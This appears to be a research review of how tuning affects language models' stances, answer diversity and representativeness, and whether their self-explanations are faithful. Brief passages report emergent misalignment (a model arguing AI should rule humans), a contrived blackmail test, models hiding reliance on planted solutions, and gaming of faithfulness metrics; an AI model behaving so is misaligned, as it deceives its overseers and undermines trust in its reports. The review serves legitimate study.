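Tuned models generally obey instructions better than base models do, but tuning improves their adherence to written rules only if the tuning examples agree with those rules. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, a small share of contrary examples made a model mostly stop following its charter. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a more successful case, in which the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini having certain traits, then on synthetic chats in which it displayed them. The chats instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in the training data.

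A rule also has to be precise enough to settle the case at hand. "Be helpful and harmless" doesn't specify what a model should say about closing the border, so two models could give opposite answers and both arguably follow it. Something other than the rule must then determine each model's answer.

### Where a model's stances come from

Bhatia and colleagues investigated which stage of training gives models their stances. They trained four base models, two from Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), and saved checkpoints throughout instruction tuning and preference tuning. They tested the models on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, and the researchers kept only those that call for a value judgment.

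Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then read each answer and gave probabilities that it supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on a topic $T$ is the average of these probabilities over questions $x$ and answers $y$:

$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,p(\text{support}),\; p(\text{neutral}),\; p(\text{oppose})\,\big]$$

Drift over a training stage is the change in each of the three numbers. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. As a further check, the team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

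The instruction-tuning comparison used two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, about 256,000 in the version used here. Alpaca has about 47,000 task-oriented examples generated by an OpenAI model. Tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of training. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

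The stances in the data differ in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues classified the examples in each dataset that resembled their test questions, and found that 72% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators intended to teach a position on immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies and often declined to give opinions. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. If a developer's rule is to give the main arguments on each side, the model trained on WildChat would therefore follow it less often than its neutral score suggests.

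The team then ran preference tuning on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each, using three algorithms: DPO; PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF; and SimPO, a method related to DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and trains the model only to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin. They conclude that preference tuning caused "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform. The table shows the change in the supportive share, in percentage points.

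| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Most of these changes are much smaller than the 38 points from WildChat. But SimPO's 18 points on immigration exceed the 15 that Alpaca added during instruction tuning, and a 27-point shift on climate change is hardly minimal. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 40 times higher for instruction tuning than for PPO and SimPO. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how these common recipes change stances than of what each kind of training could do.

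Similar evidence comes from a much larger model family. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and instruction tuning combined, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and does not claim the finding applies to other model families.

### When the preferred answer takes the other side

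Preference tuning may leave a model's stances unchanged because its data contain few contrasts between stances. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. For example, if both answers to the immigration question are balanced and the better organised one is preferred, the model is trained to organise its answers better.

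To test this explanation, they built a dataset in which the answers did disagree. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. One version of the data always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer. For the smaller Llama model after tuning on WildChat, the table gives the change in the rewarded stance in percentage points.

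| Topic and rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | −1* | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |

\* Change in the opposing share; the supportive share did not change.

Preference tuning with DPO can overturn the stance a model acquired in instruction tuning. It shifted a mostly neutral model's answers on abortion to strong support or strong opposition, depending only on which answers the researchers labelled as preferred.

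PPO's apparently small drifts are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to the KL penalty, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger drifts. But their DPO runs used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for part of the difference. PPO also produced large drifts in the models tuned on Alpaca when opposition was the rewarded stance, with shifts of 37 points on immigration and 54 on economic and social policy. The paper prints identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models tuned on Alpaca, presumably by mistake, so it isn't clear which model these numbers describe.

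Calling a model's stances "more value-aligned" is meaningful only once someone specifies the stance they want. Training on WildChat made the Llama model better for a developer who wants neutrality on immigration, while training on Alpaca made it better for one who wants support for immigration. Either developer could then undo the result with about nine thousand well-chosen comparisons.

### How a small majority can take over

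Even if raters disagree with one another, preference tuning can produce a model that almost always gives the same answer. This follows from the reweighting formula for preference tuning. Suppose a model gives only two kinds of answer to the immigration question, and a share $p$ of raters prefers the answer that says no. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the answers is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the starting model says no with probability $q_0$, the optimal tuned model says no with probability $q$, where

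$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer "no" to "yes", and the starting model gives each answer half the time. At β = 1, the tuned model says "no" 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.5, it says "no" 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, the value that Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, and the model says "no" 98% of the time. The answer that 40% of raters preferred nearly disappears. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model toward overrepresenting the majority's answer whenever β is below 1.

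The formula applies only to preference tuning with a KL penalty. In instruction tuning, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the spread of answers in its data, so how much the outputs narrow depends on how varied the data are. Karouzos and colleagues measured both effects by following Olmo 3 7B through its published checkpoints. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and took the average distance between pairs. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

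| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity when it learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned Think checkpoint and regained some diversity by training on more varied sources, but DPO then removed much of that gain. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its diversity. Switching off the Think models' chain of thought did not bring the diversity back, so the narrowing came from the weights, not from reasoning before answering.

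Some narrowing is desirable, as when a maths model becomes less diverse because it stops giving wrong answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% of the loss in diversity remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, but on the instruction-following test IFEval, 83% remained. On PRISM, the source of the immigration question, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity. Its answers to the same question still contradicted each other fairly often, which could reflect a real range of views or just inconsistency. The Instruct version's answers had become more alike in both their claims and their style.

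The stories that won 97% of their comparisons were also more alike than the base model's. By one measure, 16 samples from the base model contained about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for either tuned version. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model. The tuning that raised approval also reduced variety, so it made the model better aligned under one meaning and probably worse under another.

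### Matching what people say

A model can give varied answers that look nothing like a population's, so diversity alone doesn't make it representative. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with survey results on 59 economic questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019. They tested three base models and their tuned versions in two ways. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, it states what percentage of people would choose each option.

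They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. If a country splits 60 to 40 on immigration and a model always says no, the distance is 0.40. These are the averages over the whole population and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants:

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
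|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at emulation, and the tuned models were usually better at estimation. A tuned model may correctly estimate that a country is divided and still give one side's answer every time. The base models also understated the differences between the groups they simulated, at about 70% of their real size. The tuned models roughly doubled the real differences, which suggests that they were portraying stereotypes.

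However, base models are not accurate in absolute terms. In emulation, two of the three had about the same error as assigning 25% to each of the four options, which gives 0.271. The base models did better on a second measure that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring option, so they seem to get the general direction of opinion right more often than the exact percentages. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people mostly agree. This is roughly what we would expect if tuning concentrates probability on a single answer.

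### Matching what people do

Values also show in choices, and people don't always choose what they would endorse. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether tuning pulls a model's predictions towards how people should act and away from how they do act. They compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

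- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round.
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product over 20 rounds, and a buyer decides each time whether to believe the description and buy.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can walk away to deal with someone else.
- In the repeated matrix games, people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, or of Battle of the Sexes, where both want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

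For every decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game up to that point, then read the probabilities of the tokens for the available choices. If "accept" had probability 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. They correlated these predictions with what people had done and recorded which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the available choices, or in which both predicted poorly.

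Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The prompt format explains little of their advantage. Base models still won by 5 to 1 when both models received the same plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's chat template. Explicitly asking the tuned models to predict what a human would do didn't help them either. In bargaining, the gap was wider for larger models.

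The result reversed in simpler settings. Tuned models won 57 comparisons to 14 on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involved no opponent. They also led in the first round of the longer games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, but base models won the later bargaining rounds by 82 to 4. Tuned models thus do worse where people respond to what the other player has done, for instance by retaliating against an unfair offer.

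Shapira and colleagues explain this with the same reweighting formula. Raters favour fair and cooperative behaviour, so tuning reduces the probability of bluffing and revenge, which are common in long games. The one-shot games partly support a different account, in which tuning may bias models towards textbook answers as much as towards conduct that raters approve of. In these games, tuned models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own (an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28). People's choices in these games were also closer to it. But the equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray, which raters would be unlikely to approve as fair, and tuned models still beat base models there, by 57 to 14.

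A correlation can be high even if all of a model's probabilities are too high, as long as the model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people accept more often. The games therefore show that base models are better at predicting when people will accept or refuse, but not that they match how often people do so. The players' opponents were language models, though most players did not know it.

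When the goal is to match a population, the claim about tuning mostly fails if the model has to speak or act as a member of that population over time. It mostly holds if someone asks the model for an estimate, or if the decision is simple enough that people roughly follow textbook advice.

### Side effects on other values

A developer who changes one of a model's values may also change others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to measure these side effects. They used a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts 56 specific values into ten broad ones such as Security, Power and Benevolence. They had a language model write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each combination of scene and specific value, the model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 samples.

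They rated how four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) judged these actions before and after trying to strengthen or weaken a value. Most experiments did this with a prompt containing two, four or eight examples, and only Qwen received further training. All four models were already tuned, so the results concern later adjustments, not the step from a base model to an assistant.

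In one example, set at a crowded community health fair, the model at first guides families towards services and offers to watch their children. After a prompt that suppresses Power, it waits quietly and avoids directing anyone, which makes it less helpful as well as less domineering.

To measure such effects, Chen and Shen calculated how much each value shifted in each scene, then correlated the shifts of every pair of values. The overall tax combines these correlations into one number. With ten values, and leaving out each value's correlation with itself, it is three times the typical (root-mean-square) correlation between two values. Prompting produced an overall tax between 0.09 and 0.15, so the typical correlation was only about 0.03 to 0.05. That average link looks weak, and running an unchanged model twice would help check how much of it is noise. Some pairs moved together much more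 than others, and Conformity, Tradition and Security were often among the most connected values.

The tax is also a poor guide to how well an intervention works. With eight examples, suppressing Hedonism moved Gemini by 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet the tax was 0.13 for both. Chen and Shen write that instruction tuning achieved more of the intended change in Qwen than DPO did, at a lower tax, but their figures are mixed. DPO was better at suppressing Power, while instruction tuning was better at suppressing Stimulation. When they tried to strengthen Security, both methods weakened it on average.

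Narrow training on bad behaviour can have much larger side effects, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over humans. The effect largely vanished when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a class they were taking or teaching. The flawed code was the same, so the model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

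This makes it difficult to predict a model's values by inspecting its tuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that deleting every tuning example that displays an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove that trait from the model. The traits the team studied in Gemini included negative emotion and, in a highly contrived test, a willingness to blackmail.

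## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, models described and endorsed a charter whether or not they followed it. A model's explanation of a single answer can be just as misleading. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a tuned model. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a text (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The text describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the second sentence is "An older man is outdoors."

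The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, with the explanation that the man could be sweeping inside a building. The researchers then changed "the building" to "the greyish building" and asked again in a fresh session. The model now gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, with the explanation that the man is sweeping the ground, "which implies he is outdoors."

The new explanation is plausible because a reader would find it sensible, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out the word that changed the answer. The sweeping may well have contributed, but it appears in both versions of the text, so it can't explain why the answer changed. A reader would also have little reason to be suspicious, since the dataset labels this example as entailment and the extra word therefore changed a wrong answer into the right one.

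Since none of the training objectives rewards faithfulness directly, and reading an explanation can't reveal it, researchers need other ways to test whether tuning improves it. (Whether an answer depends on reasoning the model wrote beforehand is a separate question, and it doesn't arise for explanations written after the answer.)

### Testing an explanation by changing the input

One way to test an explanation is to change the input and see whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had the model make the change itself. In their opening example, Llama 2 70B rejects a job applicant who has a biology degree. When asked to make a small edit to the résumé that would reverse the decision, it replaces the degree with one in computer science. The edit counts as a faithful explanation if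 the model accepts the new résumé in a separate session. They also asked models to list or black out the words they needed for an answer, then checked whether the models could still answer without those words.

The results varied by model, task and type of explanation. Llama 2 70B's edits were reliable only when it judged whether film reviews were positive, and its lists of important words were reliable only on two other tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not generally trust such explanations, though they noted that a failed check might be caused by the prompt. They tested only chat-tuned models, so their results can't show whether tuning helped. Researchers still use the method, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts its prompts.

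These checks only work for explanations in a special format. For explanations in ordinary prose, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed the Counterfactual Test in 2023. In the version that Siegel and colleagues ran, it has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A program inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. A language model rates how natural the resulting sentences are, and the researchers keep the top 5%.
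3. The model answers and explains again in a fresh session. It always picks its most probable next token, so chance can't change the answer.
4. A program records whether the answer changed, and whether the new explanation contains the inserted word or another form of it.

Write $I_i = 1$ if insertion $i$ changed the answer and $E_i = 1$ if the explanation mentioned the word, with 0 otherwise. The test score is the share of influential words that the explanations mentioned:

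$$\text{CT} = \frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

The "greyish" explanation fails. In another example, the researchers inserted "exultantly" into a sentence about a class enjoying a field trip, which changed the same model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction". The explanation passes because it quoted the inserted word.

A model can get a perfect score on this test without revealing anything about how it chose its answers. If it answers at random and repeats the whole question as its explanation, the inserted word is always there, so it scores 100% even though the explanation doesn't show which words mattered. The blacking-out check has a similar weakness because a model could black out the entire text, though Madsen and colleagues did not see any model do so.

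The remedy is to look at the unimportant words as well. In 2024 Siegel and three colleagues proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which correlates mentions with the size of the shift in the model's answer probabilities, measured as total variation distance (0.94 for "greyish"). Their later paper simplifies this to the phi-CCT, which correlates mentions with whether the answer changed. The phi-CCT explains 92% of the variance in the CCT across models and prompts, while the original Counterfactual Test explains only 9%. The phi-CCT also works for closed models that don't disclose token probabilities.

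If a model mentions inserted words 90% of the time regardless of their importance, it scores 90% on the original test but about zero on the phi-CCT. If it always mentions them, the phi-CCT is undefined because there is no variation to correlate. This matters more now that researchers have started training models on such scores. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) derives a training signal from these counterfactuals, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the highest- and lowest-scoring explanations as preference pairs for DPO. A model could still game even the correlational tests somewhat by learning to mention only adjectives and adverbs.

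Checking whether an explanation contains the inserted word is also crude. The test would probably count an explanation that cited "the grey building" as missing "greyish", and it would count one that called the inserted word irrelevant as mentioning it. The test also treats a second sufficient reason as unimportant, because adding it to a text that already contains one doesn't change the answer.

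### How length affects the scores

Suppose researchers make 2,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer. A terse explainer mentions 35% of the words that mattered and 5% of the rest. A wordy one mentions 80% and 50%. In counts:

| | Mattered, mentioned | Mattered, omitted | Didn't matter, mentioned | Didn't matter, omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 35 | 65 | 95 | 1,805 |
| Wordy | 80 | 20 | 950 | 950 |

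The wordy explainer scores 80% on the original test and the other scores 35%. Yet by one reasonable standard they are equally informative, because each is 30 percentage points more likely to mention a word that mattered than one that didn't.

The phi-CCT favours the terse one. Let $h$ be the share of influential words mentioned, $f$ the share of the other words mentioned, and $k$ the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others, here 100/1,900. Then

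$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(hk+f)\,\big((1-h)k+(1-f)\big)}}$$

This gives about 0.27 for the terse explainer and 0.13 for the wordy one. The numerator is the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the denominator. Influential words are rare, and the wordy explainer also mentions half of the other words, so its mentions are a weak sign that a word mattered. When the terse explainer mentions a word, there is a 27% chance (35 of 130) that the word changed the answer, compared with 8% for the wordy one.

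The scores also depend on which insertions the researchers happen to try. Siegel and colleagues report that only 1.4% of insertions changed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on ComVE, a dataset of pairs of sentences in which one violates common sense. The same two explainers would get these phi-CCT scores at different rates:

| Insertions that change the answer | Terse | Wordy |
|---|---|---|
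| 1.4% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The explanations do not differ between the rows. A model that is less affected by irrelevant insertions could therefore get a lower phi-CCT than one that is more affected, even if their explanations are equally discriminating.

To avoid both problems, Siegel and colleagues proposed the F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot $h$ against $f$ for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points and two corner points, which represent mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. An explainer whose mentions carry no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

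With a single point, the area is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-f)$, so the terse and wordy explainers both score 0.65. If they are one model following different instructions, its boundary runs through both points and it scores 0.72. A model therefore gets a higher F-AUROC if it can usefully vary its level of detail. The score doesn't depend on how often insertions change the answer, though $h$ is harder to estimate when changes are rare.

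### Base and tuned models under the counterfactual tests

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, including 34 base models paired with their tuned versions. They made 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets: ComVE, e-SNLI (the inference task from the "greyish" example) and ECQA (common-sense questions with five options).

Neither kind of model was better overall on the phi-CCT. Tuned models did best on ECQA and base models on e-SNLI, and the length of the explanations seems to account for much of this. Each base model received ten worked examples with human-written explanations, and its own explanations were about as long as those. On ECQA, the human explanations were longer than the ones tuned models normally write, and base models mentioned more inserted words of both kinds than tuned models did. On e-SNLI and ComVE, the human explanations were shorter, and base models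 mentioned fewer of both. The models that wrote less did better on the two datasets with a clear winner, as the terse and wordy explainers would lead us to expect.

The tuned models provide a partial check on this. The researchers also gave them the human-written explanations as examples, which brought their explanations closer to the human ones in length. The scores fell between those of the other two setups. The weights hadn't changed, so the prompt alone must have produced that part of the difference.

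They then plotted $h$ against $f$ for Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. A base model and its tuned version often sat at different points along what looked like the same curve, so at the same rate of irrelevant mentions, they would mention about as many relevant words. Tuning lets users choose how much detail they want, which is useful, but it doesn't clearly make explanations better at separating the words that mattered from the words that didn't. The F-AUROC can't be used to compare base and tuned models directly, because base models don't reliably follow instructions about length and the researchers calculated it only for tuned models.

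Size had a much clearer effect. Within each family, larger tuned models had higher F-AUROC scores, and every measure rose with accuracy on the task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) partly supports this with a different test, in which a second model tries to predict how the first will answer a related question, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 36.5% of the second model's errors. This benefit grew steadily with size among six Qwen 3 models and tended to grow among Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. The gains from size may therefore level off once a model is moderately capable.

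### Comparing causes inside the model

The counterfactual tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object that such tests measure whether a model is consistent with itself, which is weaker than measuring whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) responded in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* with a measure called Causal Faithfulness, which uses activation patching to look inside the model.

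Suppose a model reads "He ate the soup with a fork" and confirms that the sentence makes no sense. Replacing "fork" with "spoon" reverses its answer. The researchers then run the model on the "spoon" sentence, but copy in the internal state from the "fork" run at one position in the text and one layer of the network. If this makes the original answer more probable again, that state carried information that affected the answer, and the increase in probability is its causal effect. Repeating this at every layer and every position from the replaced word onwards gives a grid of effects, $C_a$.

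They then build a second grid, $C_e$, in the same way for the words of the explanation, averaging the effects over its tokens. Causal Faithfulness is the cosine similarity of the two grids:

$$\text{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a\rVert\,\lVert C_e\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the same states affect the answer and the explanation in the same proportions. For example, two grids with two entries each score 1 if the effects on the answer are 0.8 and 0.1 and those on the explanation are 0.4 and 0.05, even though the effects on the explanation are half as large. If the effects on the explanation are instead 0.1 and 0.4, the score falls to 0.36.

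Yeo and colleagues applied this to the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, with 100 samples per task. The tasks were e-SNLI, ComVE and CoS-E, another set of common-sense questions with five options. The table lists the base model's score first, then the tuned model's, both multiplied by 100.

| Size | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13 → 25 | 8 → 11 | −6 → 44 |
| 9B | 18 → 39 | 26 → 41 | 24 → 40 |
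| 27B | 34 → 37 | 34 → 39 | 39 → 51 |

The tuned model scored higher in all nine comparisons, although the gaps were smallest at 27 billion parameters on two of the three tasks. Yeo and colleagues suggest that base models may lack an internal understanding of what it means to explain their own decision, so different states drive the answer and the explanation.

They also had GPT-4o rate how plausible the explanations were on e-SNLI and ComVE, using six statements such as "This is a good explanation". Plausibility and Causal Faithfulness rose together, and tuned models tended to be high on both. The researchers advise caution because the sample was small. The ratings are also problematic because one of the six statements is that the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not observe. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that found no link between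 how convincing explanations were to people and whether they helped people predict what the model would do on a similar input.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because Siegel and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 in both versions at all three sizes. Two of the three datasets also overlap. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the measure, the examples, the prompts and the sample size.

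The measure has a large effect. Yeo and colleagues ran two other tests on the same models and tasks. One was CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. The other was their own version of the Counterfactual Test. At 27 billion parameters, the three measures gave these results, again with the base model first:

| Measure | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
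|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Faithfulness | 34 → 37 | 34 → 39 | 39 → 51 |
| CC-SHAP | 40 → 15 | 62 → 54 | 82 → 76 |
| Counterfactual test | 20 → 59 | 13 → 63 | 24 → 81 |

Tuning makes the explanations slightly more faithful, less faithful or much more faithful, depending on the row.

The bottom row is the easiest to discount because, in this version of the test, a model also passes if its answer never changes. In the 2,000-insertion example, a model that mentioned none of the inserted words would still score 95%. Yeo and colleagues tried several insertions per question, so changed answers were more common than in that example. But they report that tuned models' answers stayed the same on 10% to 70% of questions, and they say this reflects robustness rather than faithfulness. Like the original test, this version also rewards long explanations.

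They also have a reasonable argument against CC-SHAP. That method works out each word's contribution from many versions of the input with different words missing, and most of these are unlike anything the model has seen. On ComVE, activation patching gave the words they had replaced more weight than the other words in nearly 95% of cases, while CC-SHAP's attribution method did this much less often. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two inputs in activation patching differ only in the replaced words. Restoring those words at the first layer restores the whole original run, so activation patching is bound to find them important.

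It's hard to tell which measure is right without explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tries to create them by editing facts inside a model, so that one explanation in each pair should match the edited model and the other shouldn't. To test the edits, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time on an analogy task.

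More fundamentally, Causal Faithfulness and the counterfactual tests measure different things. Causal Faithfulness does not measure what an explanation means. Adding "greyish" changed both the model's answer and its explanation. That shared influence could produce a high Causal Faithfulness score, even though the explanation never mentions the word. The two studies could therefore both be right. Tuning may make a model's answers and explanations draw on the same internal states without making the explanations any better at identifying what influenced the answers. The counterfactual tests are more relevant to someone who reads explanations to find out why a model gave an answer, despite their crude method of interpreting the text.

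The examples in the Gemma study probably favour tuned models. On CoS-E and e-SNLI, Yeo and colleagues edited words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the correct answer, and they left out e-SNLI's neutral examples because these had no such marks. The influential words were therefore ones people would expect to matter. Siegel and colleagues inserted words at random, which also picks up influences nobody would expect, such as the colour of a building. A model trained to give the reasons people give should do better on words people expect to matter than on unexpected ones.

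The prompts may matter too. Yeo and colleagues gave their base models three worked examples and their tuned models none. A base model's explanation may depend more on the style of those examples and less on the question, which could lower its score, but they didn't test tuned models with the same examples. In the larger study, human-written examples clearly changed the scores of tuned models, so a similar effect is quite possible here. The Gemma study always put the explanation after the answer, while Siegel and colleagues tested both orders, and the order can affect scores considerably. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), explanations written after the answer averaged 0.303 on a version of the CCT, compared with 0.200 for reasoning written before it.

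Tuned models were also more accurate at most of these tasks, and both studies link accuracy to faithfulness. We can partly allow for this by comparing a base model with a smaller tuned model of similar accuracy in the Gemma results:

| Task | Base model (accuracy) | Tuned model (accuracy) | Causal Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 9B (58%) | 2B (58%) | 18 → 25 |
| e-SNLI | 27B (91%) | 9B (90%) | 34 → 41 |
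| ComVE | 9B (68%) | 2B (69%) | 24 → 44 |

The tuned model still leads in every comparison. On CoS-E it leads by 7 points, a third of the 21-point gap between the two 9B models, but on the other tasks accuracy doesn't seem to explain its advantage.

Sample size matters mainly for the smaller gaps. Yeo and colleagues don't report error margins in their main results. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only a guess, the difference between two averages of 100 samples would have a standard error of about 4 points. The gaps of 3 and 5 points at 27B could then easily be noise, though the gaps of 15 points or more at 9B are unlikely to be. In the larger study, only about 280 of the 20,000 ComVE insertions (1.4%) changed the answers of the largest Qwen 2.5 model, so the share of influential words that its explanations mentioned is less certain than a sample of 20,000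 would make it.

So the measure and the choice of influential words probably explain most of the conflict. Prompting could explain much of the rest, and sample size could explain little beyond the results at 27B. The evidence that tuning makes explanations more faithful comes from one model family and one measure, and it doesn't extend to the test of whether explanations name the influential words.

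Both studies compared base models with finished tuned models, so neither separates instruction tuning from preference tuning. Two other papers hint at what each does. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on correct answers alone often improved faithfulness by less than 0.01 or reduced it, while training on explanations built to be faithful helped in most settings. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) reports that optimising against a reward model made models more likely to use solutions planted in the prompt without mentioning them. Neither result supports the idea that ordinary tuning produces faithful explanations.

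### Explanations that are right by coincidence

Even a high score may be weak evidence that a model can report on its own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues point out that common-sense questions often have one natural route to the answer. A competent model will probably take that route. If it has also learned to give the reasons people find convincing, it will describe the same route, and its explanation will be faithful even if it has no access to how it reached the answer.

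This would explain why base models, which were imitating other people's explanations of other questions, did about as well as tuned ones. It would also explain why larger and more accurate models score higher, since they take the natural route more often. On this account, their explanations become more faithful because their reasoning becomes more like what people expect, without any improvement in self-knowledge. The researchers suggest testing this with questions that have several plausible routes to an answer, and insertions that affect some routes but not others, since a model that could report its own reasoning would name the route it took.

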